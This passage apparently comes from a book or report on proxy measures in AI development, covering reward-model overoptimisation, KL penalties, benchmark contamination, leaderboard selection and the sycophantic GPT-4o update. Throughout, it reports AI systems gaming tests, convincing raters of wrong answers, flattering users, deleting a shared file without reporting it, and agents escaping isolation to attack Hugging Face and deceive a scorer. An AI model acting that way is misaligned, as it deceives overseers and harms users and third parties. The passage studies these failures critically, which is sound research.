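In their model, the permitted divergence should grow with ln *M*, where *M* is the number of comparisons, so a hundred times as many comparisons allows only about 4.6 more units of divergence. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles ln *M* but raises the limit on the gain by about 41 per cent. They tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, and it accounted for 97 to 99 per cent of the variation.

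### When raters approve wrong answers

A reward model that predicted its raters' judgements perfectly would still reproduce their mistakes. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training could make a model more convincing without making it more accurate. They used programming problems and questions about long passages because they could check the answers to both. Raters had three minutes to judge an answer about a passage and ten minutes to judge a program.

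For the questions, the researchers trained one policy on a reward model fitted to judgements of similar answers and another on a reward model fitted to general votes between chatbots. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model. In a pilot study, raters typically checked a program with two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests.

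| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar answers | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely changed correctness. The trained models supported wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more believable invented evidence. Their programs were harder to read, and some wrong ones passed every test the raters wrote. The raters spent at least as much time on these answers as on the untrained models' answers, so carelessness does not explain the result.

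Chandna, Fluri and Carroll have since challenged this evidence in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They reviewed the code and argue that major bugs made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claim. Wen and colleagues had checked their training by rewarding correctness directly, which improved correctness, but that result does not rule out bugs in the other runs.

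The raters did approve more wrong answers from the trained models, regardless of how those models were produced, but it is now unclear whether ordinary preference training produces such models. The corrected experiment covers only one of the three settings, so the question remains open for the other two.

There is evidence that human raters reward the wrong things. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises work by Sharma and colleagues, who found that raters in a dataset from the AI company Anthropic were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. Optimising for such preferences sometimes made models less truthful. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model excessively flattering.

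### When a drift penalty fails

In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the KL penalty worked like stopping training early. It limited how far the policy moved from its starting point, but at any given distance the gold score was the same with or without it. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that a KL penalty can fail completely if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed. A policy can then achieve an extremely high average score by giving ordinary answers almost every time and, very rarely, one whose score is vastly inflated by error.

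Suppose the starting model's answers have an average score of 0, and the probability of a score above *t* is 1/*t*³. A new policy gives an answer scoring above *t* with probability 10/*t* and otherwise behaves as before. This raises the average score by at least about 10. The KL divergence is only about 0.15 if *t* is 1,000, and about 0.0003 if *t* is a million. The policy can therefore get the same gain in score with almost no measured drift, even though its answers are no more useful on average. If the scores were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the same gain would require a divergence of at least 50.

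Kwa and colleagues prove that if the reward model's errors are light-tailed and independent of the true quality, weakening the penalty lets that quality rise without limit, provided it has no upper limit.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. The scores of answers written by a chatbot looked roughly normal. They also searched for text with unusually high scores, but a policy that used the best example 1 per cent of the time would gain less than 0.03 in average score at a divergence of about 13. The catastrophic case therefore seems unlikely for these reward models. However, light tails alone are not enough to make a penalty safe. Independence is more doubtful, and they write that it seems to fail in practice.

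*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) assumes only that the proxy and the true reward are positively correlated across the starting policy's behaviour. It defines reward hacking as optimising the proxy in a way that leaves the true reward lower than it was at the start. In the reinforcement learning example, the true reward is already past its peak at a distance of 6, but the policy does not meet this definition of hacking until 12.2.

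Their theorem uses a different measure of drift, the χ² (chi-squared) divergence. If an answer becomes 1,000 times likelier, it counts as ln 1,000, or 6.9, in the average that gives the KL divergence, but as 999 in the one for χ². With both rewards in standard deviations, the gain in true reward is at least

(1/*r*) × (gain in proxy − √((1 − *r*²) × χ²)).

Suppose *r* is 0.8 and the proxy rises by one standard deviation. If χ² is 1, the true reward must rise by at least 0.5 standard deviations. If χ² is 4, the lower bound is −0.25, so the policy might be worse than the starting model. The χ² penalty also prevents the trick with rare answers. When *t* is 1,000, the policy that uses this trick has a KL divergence of 0.15 but a χ² divergence of about 100,000.

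Laidlaw and colleagues tested both penalties on a language model, using a larger reward model as the true reward.

| Training | True reward |
|---|---|
| Starting policy | 16.37 |
| No penalty | 9.16 |
| KL penalty | 16.81 |
| χ² penalty | 16.94 |

Either penalty prevented the collapse. The difference between their results is smaller than the variation between runs with the KL penalty, so the comparison is weak evidence that χ² is better for chatbots. The table also shows each method at its best penalty strength, which a developer would find harder to choose without access to the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues found that enough optimisation could exploit the larger reward model too, so they did not train a policy directly on it.

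The choice of what to penalise mattered more in tasks with many steps. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, the proxy gave too much weight to the cost of insulin. A policy could differ only slightly from the starting policy in its choices at each step and still push the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Penalising changes in the situations the policy reached improved on the starting policy, while penalising changes in individual choices did not. The two penalties are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single answer, but they may differ for AI agents that take many actions.

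### Does a more accurate reward model train a better policy?

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of comparisons in which it picks the better answer. They could save a great deal of computing if accuracy predicted the quality of a policy trained with the reward model.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests reward models on 1,865 prompts covering subjects such as factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. For most prompts, the model has to pick the one good answer out of four. Across 113 reward models, benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with results in best-of-16 sampling on other tasks.

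Malik and colleagues also tested 17 reward models in reinforcement learning, where the benchmark was much less informative. Low scores did identify poor reward models, but those scoring from about 50 to 68 produced similarly good policies. Some of the highest-scoring reward models barely helped because they came from a different base model than the policy. Malik and colleagues advise developers to copy a good reward model's training recipe and apply it to their own base model.

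Part of the explanation is that best-of-n sampling needs only the right ranking. Reinforcement learning also depends on the size of the differences between scores. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that training is slow if the policy's likely answers all get nearly the same score, even if the reward model ranks them perfectly. The minimum time needed for a given improvement grows as the variance of the scores falls, in proportion to

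1 / (variance)^(1/3).

If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this minimum is ten times longer. The variance depends on which answers the policy tends to write, so a reward model can work well for one policy and badly for another.

To test this, Razin and colleagues trained five reward models and built a sixth by compressing the scores of the gold model without changing its rankings. The sixth was perfectly accurate but improved the policy more slowly than less accurate models. They also trained a policy on the gold model itself. After one pass through the training prompts, the increase in gold score had these correlations with the properties of the reward models:

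| Property | Correlation with the increase in gold score |
|---|---|
| Variance of scores | 0.83 |
| Accuracy on the policy's own answers | −0.28 |
| Accuracy on answers from other models | −0.51 |
| Average of variance and accuracy | 0.94 |

The negative correlations come from a handful of reward models, one of which the researchers designed to be accurate but slow, so they do not mean that accuracy is harmful. In longer runs with the less accurate models, the gold score levelled off sooner and could fall. Variance affects how quickly a policy improves, and accuracy affects how far it can improve before the proxy becomes misleading.

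*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) reports a similar mismatch in reward models that write their judgements as text. Some of these models only named the better of two stories, and others wrote out their reasoning first. On a fixed set of stories, the models that reasoned first agreed more often with a 32-billion-parameter gold model. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, policies trained with the models that only named a winner reached higher peak ratings from the gold model.

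With judges and policies of 4 billion parameters, the policy trained with the reasoning judge peaked at a rating of 803 and then fell to 501, while the policy trained with the non-reasoning judge peaked at 961. Raychev and colleagues trained the two kinds of judge by different methods, so reasoning may not be the cause of the difference. The gold model also gave verdicts without reasoning, and it may share blind spots with the non-reasoning judges. A smaller follow-up with another judge was inconclusive.

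Two reward models with similar accuracy can have opposite effects on the policies they train. *R-Align* (2026) trained the same starting policy with two reward models that had comparable benchmark results. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but one policy kept improving on tests of general ability, science, code and following instructions, while the other got much worse. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a policy trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model raised its scores by writing longer answers. With a 72-billion-parameter reward model, answer length stayed much more stable and the resulting policy was better. In that study too, higher benchmark scores did not reliably identify the better reward model.

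The effects of reward models for individual tastes are even harder to predict. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compared the rankings of such models on three benchmarks with their rankings after reinforcement learning. Its own benchmark had the highest rank correlation, at only 0.37, and the other two had 0.14 and 0.03. Developers can use benchmark accuracy to rule out poor reward models, but to choose among the rest they have to train a policy with each one and judge its answers by some other measure.

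## Code volume, passed tests and benchmark scores as stand-ins for finished work

Software developers can judge an AI system's work by measures that don't depend on a rater's taste. They can count the lines of code it adds, run that code against automated tests, or compare models on a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. But they want finished work, which is software that does what its users need and that other engineers can maintain. Checking for this takes a skilled reviewer's time, and some faults appear only after months of use.

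### Lines of code

Programmers distrusted line counts long before AI could write code. *Goodhart's Law in Software Engineering* lists lines added among managers' terrible metrics. Counting lines rewards bulk, as Soviet tonnage targets did. Someone who replaces 3,000 tangled lines with 1,000 clear ones scores −2,000 on net lines added, even though they have usually improved the program.

In 1982 Apple's managers asked the engineers working on the Lisa computer to report on a weekly form how many lines of code they had written. One of the engineers, Bill Atkinson, had just made part of the graphics software much faster and about 2,000 lines shorter, and according to his colleague Andy Hertzfeld, he wrote −2,000 on the form.

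Writing code by hand took effort, so a large volume of code was some evidence that a person had spent time on a problem. AI has made code so easy to produce that volume has lost most of its value as evidence of this.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in an October 2026 securities filing that each of its engineers contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had staff inside the company for eleven weeks and estimated the pace of model improvement, a different quantity from code output. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) puts the pace on well-specified tasks at about twice what it was before.

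| | Anthropic's filing | METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Code per engineer per day | Improvement in models per year |
| Recent period | July to September 2026 | Since October 2025 |
| Earlier period | 2024 | March 2024 to October 2025 |
| Ratio | More than 45 | About 2 |

The filing's ratio compares two levels of output, while METR's compares two rates of improvement. Both ratios could stay the same for years if engineers kept writing code at the new level and the models kept improving at the faster pace.

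Building a better model also takes ideas, experiments and computing time, not just code. Suppose an engineer spent half of each week in 2024 writing code and the other half choosing what to build, waiting for experiments and interpreting results. If coding became instant and the rest took as long as before, the engineer could finish at most twice as many projects of the same kind, with twice as much code in total. A 45-fold increase therefore suggests that AI is using more lines for the same job, or writing a lot of code that wasn't worth an engineer's time before. Some of the extra code may be useful, such as a quick test of a doubtful idea, but on average it is probably worth less per line.

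METR had already found that code volume could rise while productivity fell. In a randomised trial in early 2025, experienced open-source developers took about 20 per cent longer on tasks where they could use AI, although they believed it had made them about 20 per cent faster. They also added more lines of code on those tasks. METR estimated 1.2 to 2.6 times as many for the ten developers who completed tasks both with and without access to AI.

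The slowdown finding is out of date. METR (2026) reported in February that newer tools probably speed such developers up. It also found that the trial no longer works well because developers tend to withhold the tasks on which they expect AI to help most, so METR considers its newer estimate of the benefit too low. The study also paid $50 an hour instead of $150, which may have discouraged some developers from taking part.

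Anthropic's staff have estimated that their output rose by less than their code did. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In an internal poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that their output had risen about fourfold. If the October filing counts code in the same way, code per engineer then rose more than fivefold in a single quarter, and useful work is unlikely to have risen as much.

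METR's figure is closer to what Anthropic wants because it depends on what the models can do, but it is also partly a proxy. The public evidence for it relies on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the earlier period, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave values from 1.1 to 2.9.

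Including other developers' models reduced the estimate to 1.4. METR says this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that the public models alone could fit a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. The unreleased models make that harder to argue. METR also relied on evidence that the public cannot examine, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative.

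METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI. If the pace doubled, AI would account for a rise from 1 to about 1.8 times the original pace. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so the result may not extend to more complex work. Epoch AI, the research group that built the original index, gives the same warning about an earlier acceleration it found in several AI metrics. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that models are also getting better at hard-to-score tasks. This is evidence of broad progress, but not that its speed has doubled everywhere.

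### Passing the tests

A line count doesn't measure whether code works, so developers also run automatic tests. They use these tests both to check finished programs and to train models. Training works as it does with a reward model, except that a computer runs the tests on each attempt and scores it 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail. Researchers call this *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. They also use it for mathematics, where the computer compares the model's final answer with the correct one.

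Scoring code with tests avoids some of the problems of reward models. Nobody has to rate thousands of answers, and a confident tone doesn't affect the result. But tests cover only the cases somebody thought of. Suppose a program has to recognise leap years, and it is tested on 2023, 2024 and 2026. A program that only checks whether the year is divisible by 4 will pass, but it will wrongly treat 2100 as a leap year. A test for 2100 would catch that mistake, but it is much harder to test whether the next engineer can understand the code.

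Programmers often measure how thorough their tests are by *test coverage*, the share of a program's lines that the tests run. *Goodhart's Law in Software Engineering* explains that this proxy fails when the same lines need testing in several ways, or when the worst bugs come from how the parts of a program work together. Tests that ran every line of the leap-year program would still miss the mistake about 2100.

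A program that is wrong about 2100 may still be a sincere attempt at the task, unlike *reward hacking*, which *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. For example, an agent might interfere with the scoring or use information it wasn't supposed to have. NIST, the American standards agency, calls using such information *solution contamination* when the information would not be available in the real situation the test imitates.

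Training can favour cheating. Suppose a model makes a genuine attempt 95 per cent of the time and passes on a fifth of those attempts. The other 5 per cent of the time, it cheats and always passes. Each round of training then sets the model's rate of cheating to the share of the previous round's passing attempts that involved cheating.

| | Attempts that cheat | Attempts that pass | Attempts that pass without cheating |
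|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 24% | 19% |
| After one round | 21% | 37% | 16% |
| After two rounds | 57% | 65% | 9% |
| After three rounds | 87% | 89% | 3% |

The pass rate nearly quadruples while the share of work the model actually completes falls from 19 to 3 per cent, which is a proxy failure in the strict sense. The example leaves out the main benefit of training, which is that genuine attempts get better. If genuine attempts always passed, cheating would have no advantage. Developers can also make cheating succeed less often. In this example, genuine attempts would become more common from the start if fewer than a fifth of the attempts to cheat passed.

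### Code that passes and code that maintainers accept

Code can pass its tests and still fall well short of finished work, even when no agent has cheated. METR (2025) gave 18 of the real software tasks from its trial with developers to an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then compared the test results with a manual review. The agent passed the tests on 38 per cent of the tasks, but its code very rarely passed the review. Common problems were missing tests, poor documentation and code that didn't meet the project's quality standards.

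In METR's March 2026 follow-up, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, maintainers of open-source projects reviewed AI agents' solutions to problems from those projects. They would have rejected roughly half of the solutions that passed the automatic tests. Because maintainers are not perfectly consistent, METR also had them review human-written code that the projects had already accepted, and adjusted the result for the cases in which they rejected it.

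The agents had only one attempt at each problem. A human contributor would normally revise the code after the maintainer's comments, so METR does not treat the result as a limit on what the agents could do. The solutions also came from models of mid-2024 to late 2025, and current models may do better. But for these solutions, a pass rate of 60 per cent would have overstated the share that maintainers would accept by a factor of about two.

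### How often agents cheat

In December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan began publishing results for 20 models on a test of reward hacking. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Most of the figures below come from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
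|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Gray Swan also counts behavior other than tampering with a test. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting this. The agent met the target for free space, but a person given the same job would have known not to do it that way.

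The estimates are imprecise. Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario five times, and the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 extends from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent. The test can distinguish that model from one that cheats in half its runs, but not reliably from its closest rivals. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data. It pays for the public tests itself, although it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

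Cheating rates among Google's models range from 8.0 to 62.8 per cent, so rates can differ greatly even between models from one company. A model with a low rate on these scenarios may still fail to complete its tasks, since an agent that gives up has not cheated. The scenarios may also offer more opportunities to cheat than most jobs do, so a model that cheats in half of them may cheat less often in its ordinary work.

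Small changes in a task's instructions may also affect how often agents cheat. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and 33 per cent cheated in the first round. Agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted were more likely to cheat on a new problem.

Cheating is hard to count because some of it can go unnoticed. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used a language model to read each agent's reasoning and actions, and it treats the rates it found as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases. Efroni thinks human inspection and AI judges may both be unreliable. His alternative is to build known loopholes into the tasks so that a program can detect when an agent uses one. This makes the count more reliable, but only for the loopholes that the researchers planted.

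### Leaked answers and faulty questions

Benchmarks combine many such tests into a score that developers can report for a new model. SWE-bench, for instance, contains 2,294 problems from open-source projects and runs each project's tests on the solutions. Most developers reported results on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 problems that people had checked, and the best scores reached about 80 per cent.

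OpenAI stopped reporting these scores in February 2026. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) recounts that the company had audited 138 problems that a strong model could not solve consistently and found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4 per cent), including tests that rejected correct solutions. Models from several developers could also reproduce some of the reference solutions from memory, which suggests that the answers had been in their training data.

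Flawed tests make scores too low. The 82 flawed problems alone make up about 16 per cent of the full 500, so a model that solved every sound problem and none of the flawed ones would score at most 84 per cent. Once the best scores were near 80, improving a model's programming ability could raise its score only a little. Leaked answers make scores too high, because a model that has memorised the reference solutions can pass even the unfair tests.

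Researchers call such leaks *contamination*. If a model remembers the answers to a share *c* of the problems and can solve a share *p* of the rest, its score is

*c* + (1 − *c*) × *p*.

A model that can solve 60 per cent of new problems but has memorised 30 per cent of a benchmark's answers scores 72 per cent. It would appear better than a model that can solve 65 per cent of new problems and has memorised none of the answers. Contamination that affected every model equally would raise all the scores but usually leave their order unchanged, so differences in contamination between models distort a ranking more.

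The newer benchmark SWE-bench Pro includes private code from companies to limit contamination. When it appeared, leading models scored roughly 23 per cent on it, compared with more than 70 per cent for similar models on SWE-bench Verified. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that part of the difference is due to the new problems being longer and harder, so we can't tell from the two scores how much of the older result came from memory.

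Contamination is also hard to rule out for a single model. Landgrebe and Smith cite an experiment in which researchers hid one of the wrong options in multiple-choice questions, and some commercial models could fill it in. Knowing the subject would hardly help a model reproduce the exact wording of a wrong answer. They also cite a review of 55 studies, which concluded that no detection method works consistently across types of leak and stages of training.

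Agents with access to other computers can search them for a benchmark's answers. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity benchmark escaped from their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Faisal reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages as they looked for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. A high score obtained this way would have shown skill at breaking into computers, but not at the benchmark's tasks.

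### Private versions on a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena ranks models by visitors' votes. Visitors type in a question, see replies from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer, so there is no fixed list of answers that could leak. However, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh and colleagues, 2025) found that some developers had tested many private versions of a model on the site and published only the best result. Meta had tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4.

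Choosing the best of many noisy results is an example of regressional Goodhart. If 27 versions are equally good and each one's score from votes has a standard error of 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average. A company that submits a single version gets no such advantage.

Singh and colleagues also found that the site showed companies' closed models more often than open ones and removed fewer of the closed ones. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, together received about 30 per cent. Developers can train models on these data to suit visitors' tastes, and the paper describes the result as "overfitting to Arena-specific dynamics rather than general model quality".

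The site's operators disputed several of the paper's figures. They said that all developers could test models before release and that they had published this policy in 2024. They also objected that the paper's simulation treated the versions as equally good. If the versions differ, the one with the most votes is likely to be one that people like more, and releasing it gives users something better.

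Both effects can occur at once, and new votes can separate them. If the site scores the released version only on votes cast after the selection, the part of the score due to luck disappears and the part due to visitors' real preferences remains. New votes don't remove the advantage of having had more versions to choose from or more data to train on. They also have the same weaknesses as other human ratings, because they measure only what visitors prefer after reading two answers.

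New votes don't help either if the tested version of a model differs from the one the public gets. When Meta launched Llama 4, it advertised the Arena score of an experimental version tuned for conversation. The downloadable version ranked far lower when it was tested later.

### Two models with the same index score

Combining many benchmarks into one index limits the effect of a fault in any one of them. But an index can still leave out what matters in a particular job. Epoch AI found this when it tried six recent models on tasks from its own work, as reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026).

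Epoch's staff graded the results by hand against the standard they expect of an employee. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent, although the two models roughly tie on Epoch's index. None of the six models fully met the standard on any task, but two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, rely on their first attempt and miss the most important findings.

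A gap of 17 points between tied models does not make the index a bad proxy. Suppose the index has a correlation of 0.9 with the quality of this kind of work, and the quality scores of different models have a standard deviation of 15 points. The difference between two models with the same index score would then have a standard deviation of

√2 × √(1 − 0.9²) × 15 = 9.2 points.

If the scores follow a normal distribution, about 7 per cent of tied pairs would differ by 17 points or more. With a correlation of 0.8, the share would be about 18 per cent. An index can therefore be useful for telling strong models from weak ones but of little use for choosing between two of the strongest, much as training loss is a poor guide when losses are similar.

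Epoch's test covers the work of only one research group, and other employers might rank the two models differently. Grading by hand is slow, so such a test can't include as many tasks as a benchmark. Models could grade faster, but Epoch found that they preferred their own output to better human work.

### Why rankings often survive

Landgrebe and Smith argue that faults like these seriously undermine benchmark scores as evidence of general ability. The best evidence against this view comes from researchers who built new tests and checked whether the old results held. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) did this for image recognition in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* For about a decade, researchers had compared models on the same images from ImageNet and CIFAR-10, so they might have been choosing methods that happened to suit those images.

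Recht and colleagues collected new test images for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10, so the old scores were a poor guide to how accurate a model would be even on very similar images. However, the models' ranking stayed largely the same, and the better models generally lost less accuracy. Each percentage point gained on the old test corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new ImageNet test and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 test.

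Later improvements were larger on the new images than on the original ones. If a decade of reusing the original images had produced mainly lucky results, the improvements should have been smaller on the new images. Recht and colleagues therefore concluded that the new images were probably slightly harder and that reuse had done little damage.

*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019), co-written by the computer scientist Moritz Hardt, helps explain why reusing a test set can inflate scores less than expected. Models trained for the same task tend to make mistakes on the same images, so most of the luck in a test affects their scores alike. Suppose two models each label 90 per cent of 10,000 images correctly. If their mistakes were unrelated, exactly one of them would be right on about 18 per cent of the images, and the difference between their scores would have a standard error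 of 0.42 percentage points. If exactly one is right on just 4 per cent of the images, the standard error is 0.20 points. Researchers who pick the higher-scoring model are then less likely to be picking one that was merely lucky.

Hardt argues in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* that benchmarks are mainly useful for ranking models, because rankings carry over to new data much better than scores do. In image recognition, however, researchers usually trained their models on the same images and kept the test images out of training, whereas language models learn from different collections of text, and outsiders rarely know what each collection contains.

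In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) wrote roughly a thousand new problems to match GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics questions used to test language models. Accuracy was up to 8 per cent lower on the new problems, and several families of models did worse at almost every size, though many of the leading models showed little decline. Models that were more likely to generate the text of the old problems tended to lose more accuracy on the new ones, which suggests that memorisation explains part of the drop.

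Developers can also change a ranking without any leak, by training a model on the kind of question used in a benchmark. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2024), Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt found that newer models did better than older ones with the same pretraining compute on tests of knowledge and mathematics. The newer models' advantage largely disappeared when the researchers fine-tuned every model on the same practice material.

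Such practice is not cheating, and it may teach something useful. A developer choosing a base model to train further can give all the candidates the same practice before comparing them. A customer who will use a model as released has no reason to do that, and would learn more from trying the leading candidates on a sample of their own work.

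## How an error at one stage of training reaches the next

Each stage of a chatbot's development, from pretraining to pre-release testing, uses its own measures. A fault in one measure may do little damage if a later check catches it, but it can also go undetected or change the model in ways that last into later training.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has described one such failure in unusual detail. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April.

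OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains such updates with several reward signals at once, including signals for whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The weight given to each signal shapes how the finished model behaves.

The April update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The signal is useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users may also reward an answer for agreeing with them. OpenAI had also made other changes, including better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but the company believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

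A simple example shows how this could happen. Suppose the main signal scores a flattering answer 1 point below a frank one, while user feedback scores it 1.5 points above. If user feedback has weight *w* and the main signal has weight 1 − *w*, the flattering answer gains

1.5*w* − (1 − *w*) = 2.5*w* − 1.

Training favours flattery only if *w* is above 0.4. If *w* starts at zero and three changes each raise it by 0.15, any one or two of them would be harmless, but all three together would raise it to 0.45. OpenAI has not published its weights, and it called its explanation an early assessment.

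OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter post from the week of the withdrawal, blames too much focus on short-term feedback. A thumbs-up records a user's immediate reaction to an answer. If the answer praises a bad business plan, it may be months before the user finds out the plan was bad.

### What the checks missed

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes how OpenAI chose this version. Engineers made many candidates, kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety, then A/B tested these with some users. One candidate, known internally as HH, stood out because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back each day.

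| Check | Result for the update | Information it lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Generally good | No launch test tracked sycophancy |
| Safety tests | Among the best candidates | They mostly looked for harm by malicious users |
| A/B test | Users liked it and returned more often | Whether the answers they liked were good for them |
| Expert testers | Some thought it "felt" slightly off | A measurement to set against the other results |

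Accounts of the expert testing differ. OpenAI writes that its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. In both accounts, the company had a warning before the release. It went ahead because of the positive results from users, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

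The A/B test was a poor check on the new reward signal because it partly measured the same thing, users' approval. It recorded thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' preferences between answers, and how much they used the product. A model trained to earn approval will tend to do well on such a test whether it helps users or flatters them. The offline tests did not depend on users' approval, but none of them measured flattery.

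Checks that miss the same faults provide much less protection than checks that fail for unrelated reasons. Suppose a faulty update has a 20 per cent chance of passing each of three checks. It will pass all three 0.8 per cent of the time if the checks fail for unrelated reasons, but 20 per cent of the time if they all miss the same fault.

The A/B test may have accurately measured what most users liked, since the complaints after the release came from ChatGPT's most vocal users, who are not a random sample. OpenAI mistakenly treated users' approval as sufficient evidence that the model served them well.

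Some of the flattery remained after OpenAI withdrew the update. The company went back to a version from late March, whose gains in mathematics, science and coding it wanted to keep. But its chief executive, Sam Altman, had complained that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries count the March version among them. An A/B test that compares each new version only with the one before it can miss a fault they share.

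OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and give more weight to hands-on testing. It also planned to give long-term satisfaction more weight in training, and said that problems with a model's behaviour could block a launch even when the A/B results looked good. That last change matters most, since some of its testers had already noticed something wrong. But commercial pressure to raise usage remained. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT sent staff a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year.

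### When only some users reward bad advice

An average can hide harm to a minority of users. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, trained 11 models on simulated conversations, using another language model's prediction of each user's satisfaction as the reward. Half of the simulated users were easy to win over with harmful answers, such as approval for a dangerous plan, and half were more cautious.

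One trained model encouraged a user who wanted to be a fashion model to take up smoking to stay thin. When a tired parent mentioned that a friend had recommended smoking, the same model suggested relaxation exercises instead. An A/B test that averaged satisfaction over both kinds of user would have recorded both as satisfied and missed the harmful advice.

Larger models exploited the susceptible users less in simulated therapy but more when they gave general advice or discussed politics. Most safety benchmarks did not predict which models would exploit these users. Sycophancy scores did, but only for general advice, where models that had scored as less sycophantic before training exploited users less (a rank correlation of −0.87). This supports OpenAI's decision to test for sycophancy, though such a test would probably miss some cases. The experiment used 11 fairly small models and simulated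 users, so it shows that selective flattery can arise but doesn't measure how common it is in commercial chatbots.

### Goblins in the next model

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how a mostly harmless error passed from one model to the next. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the company found that ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" had risen by 175 per cent. It later traced much of the increase to "Nerdy", a playful personality that users could select. Nerdy accounted for 2.5 per cent of responses but two thirds of all goblin mentions.

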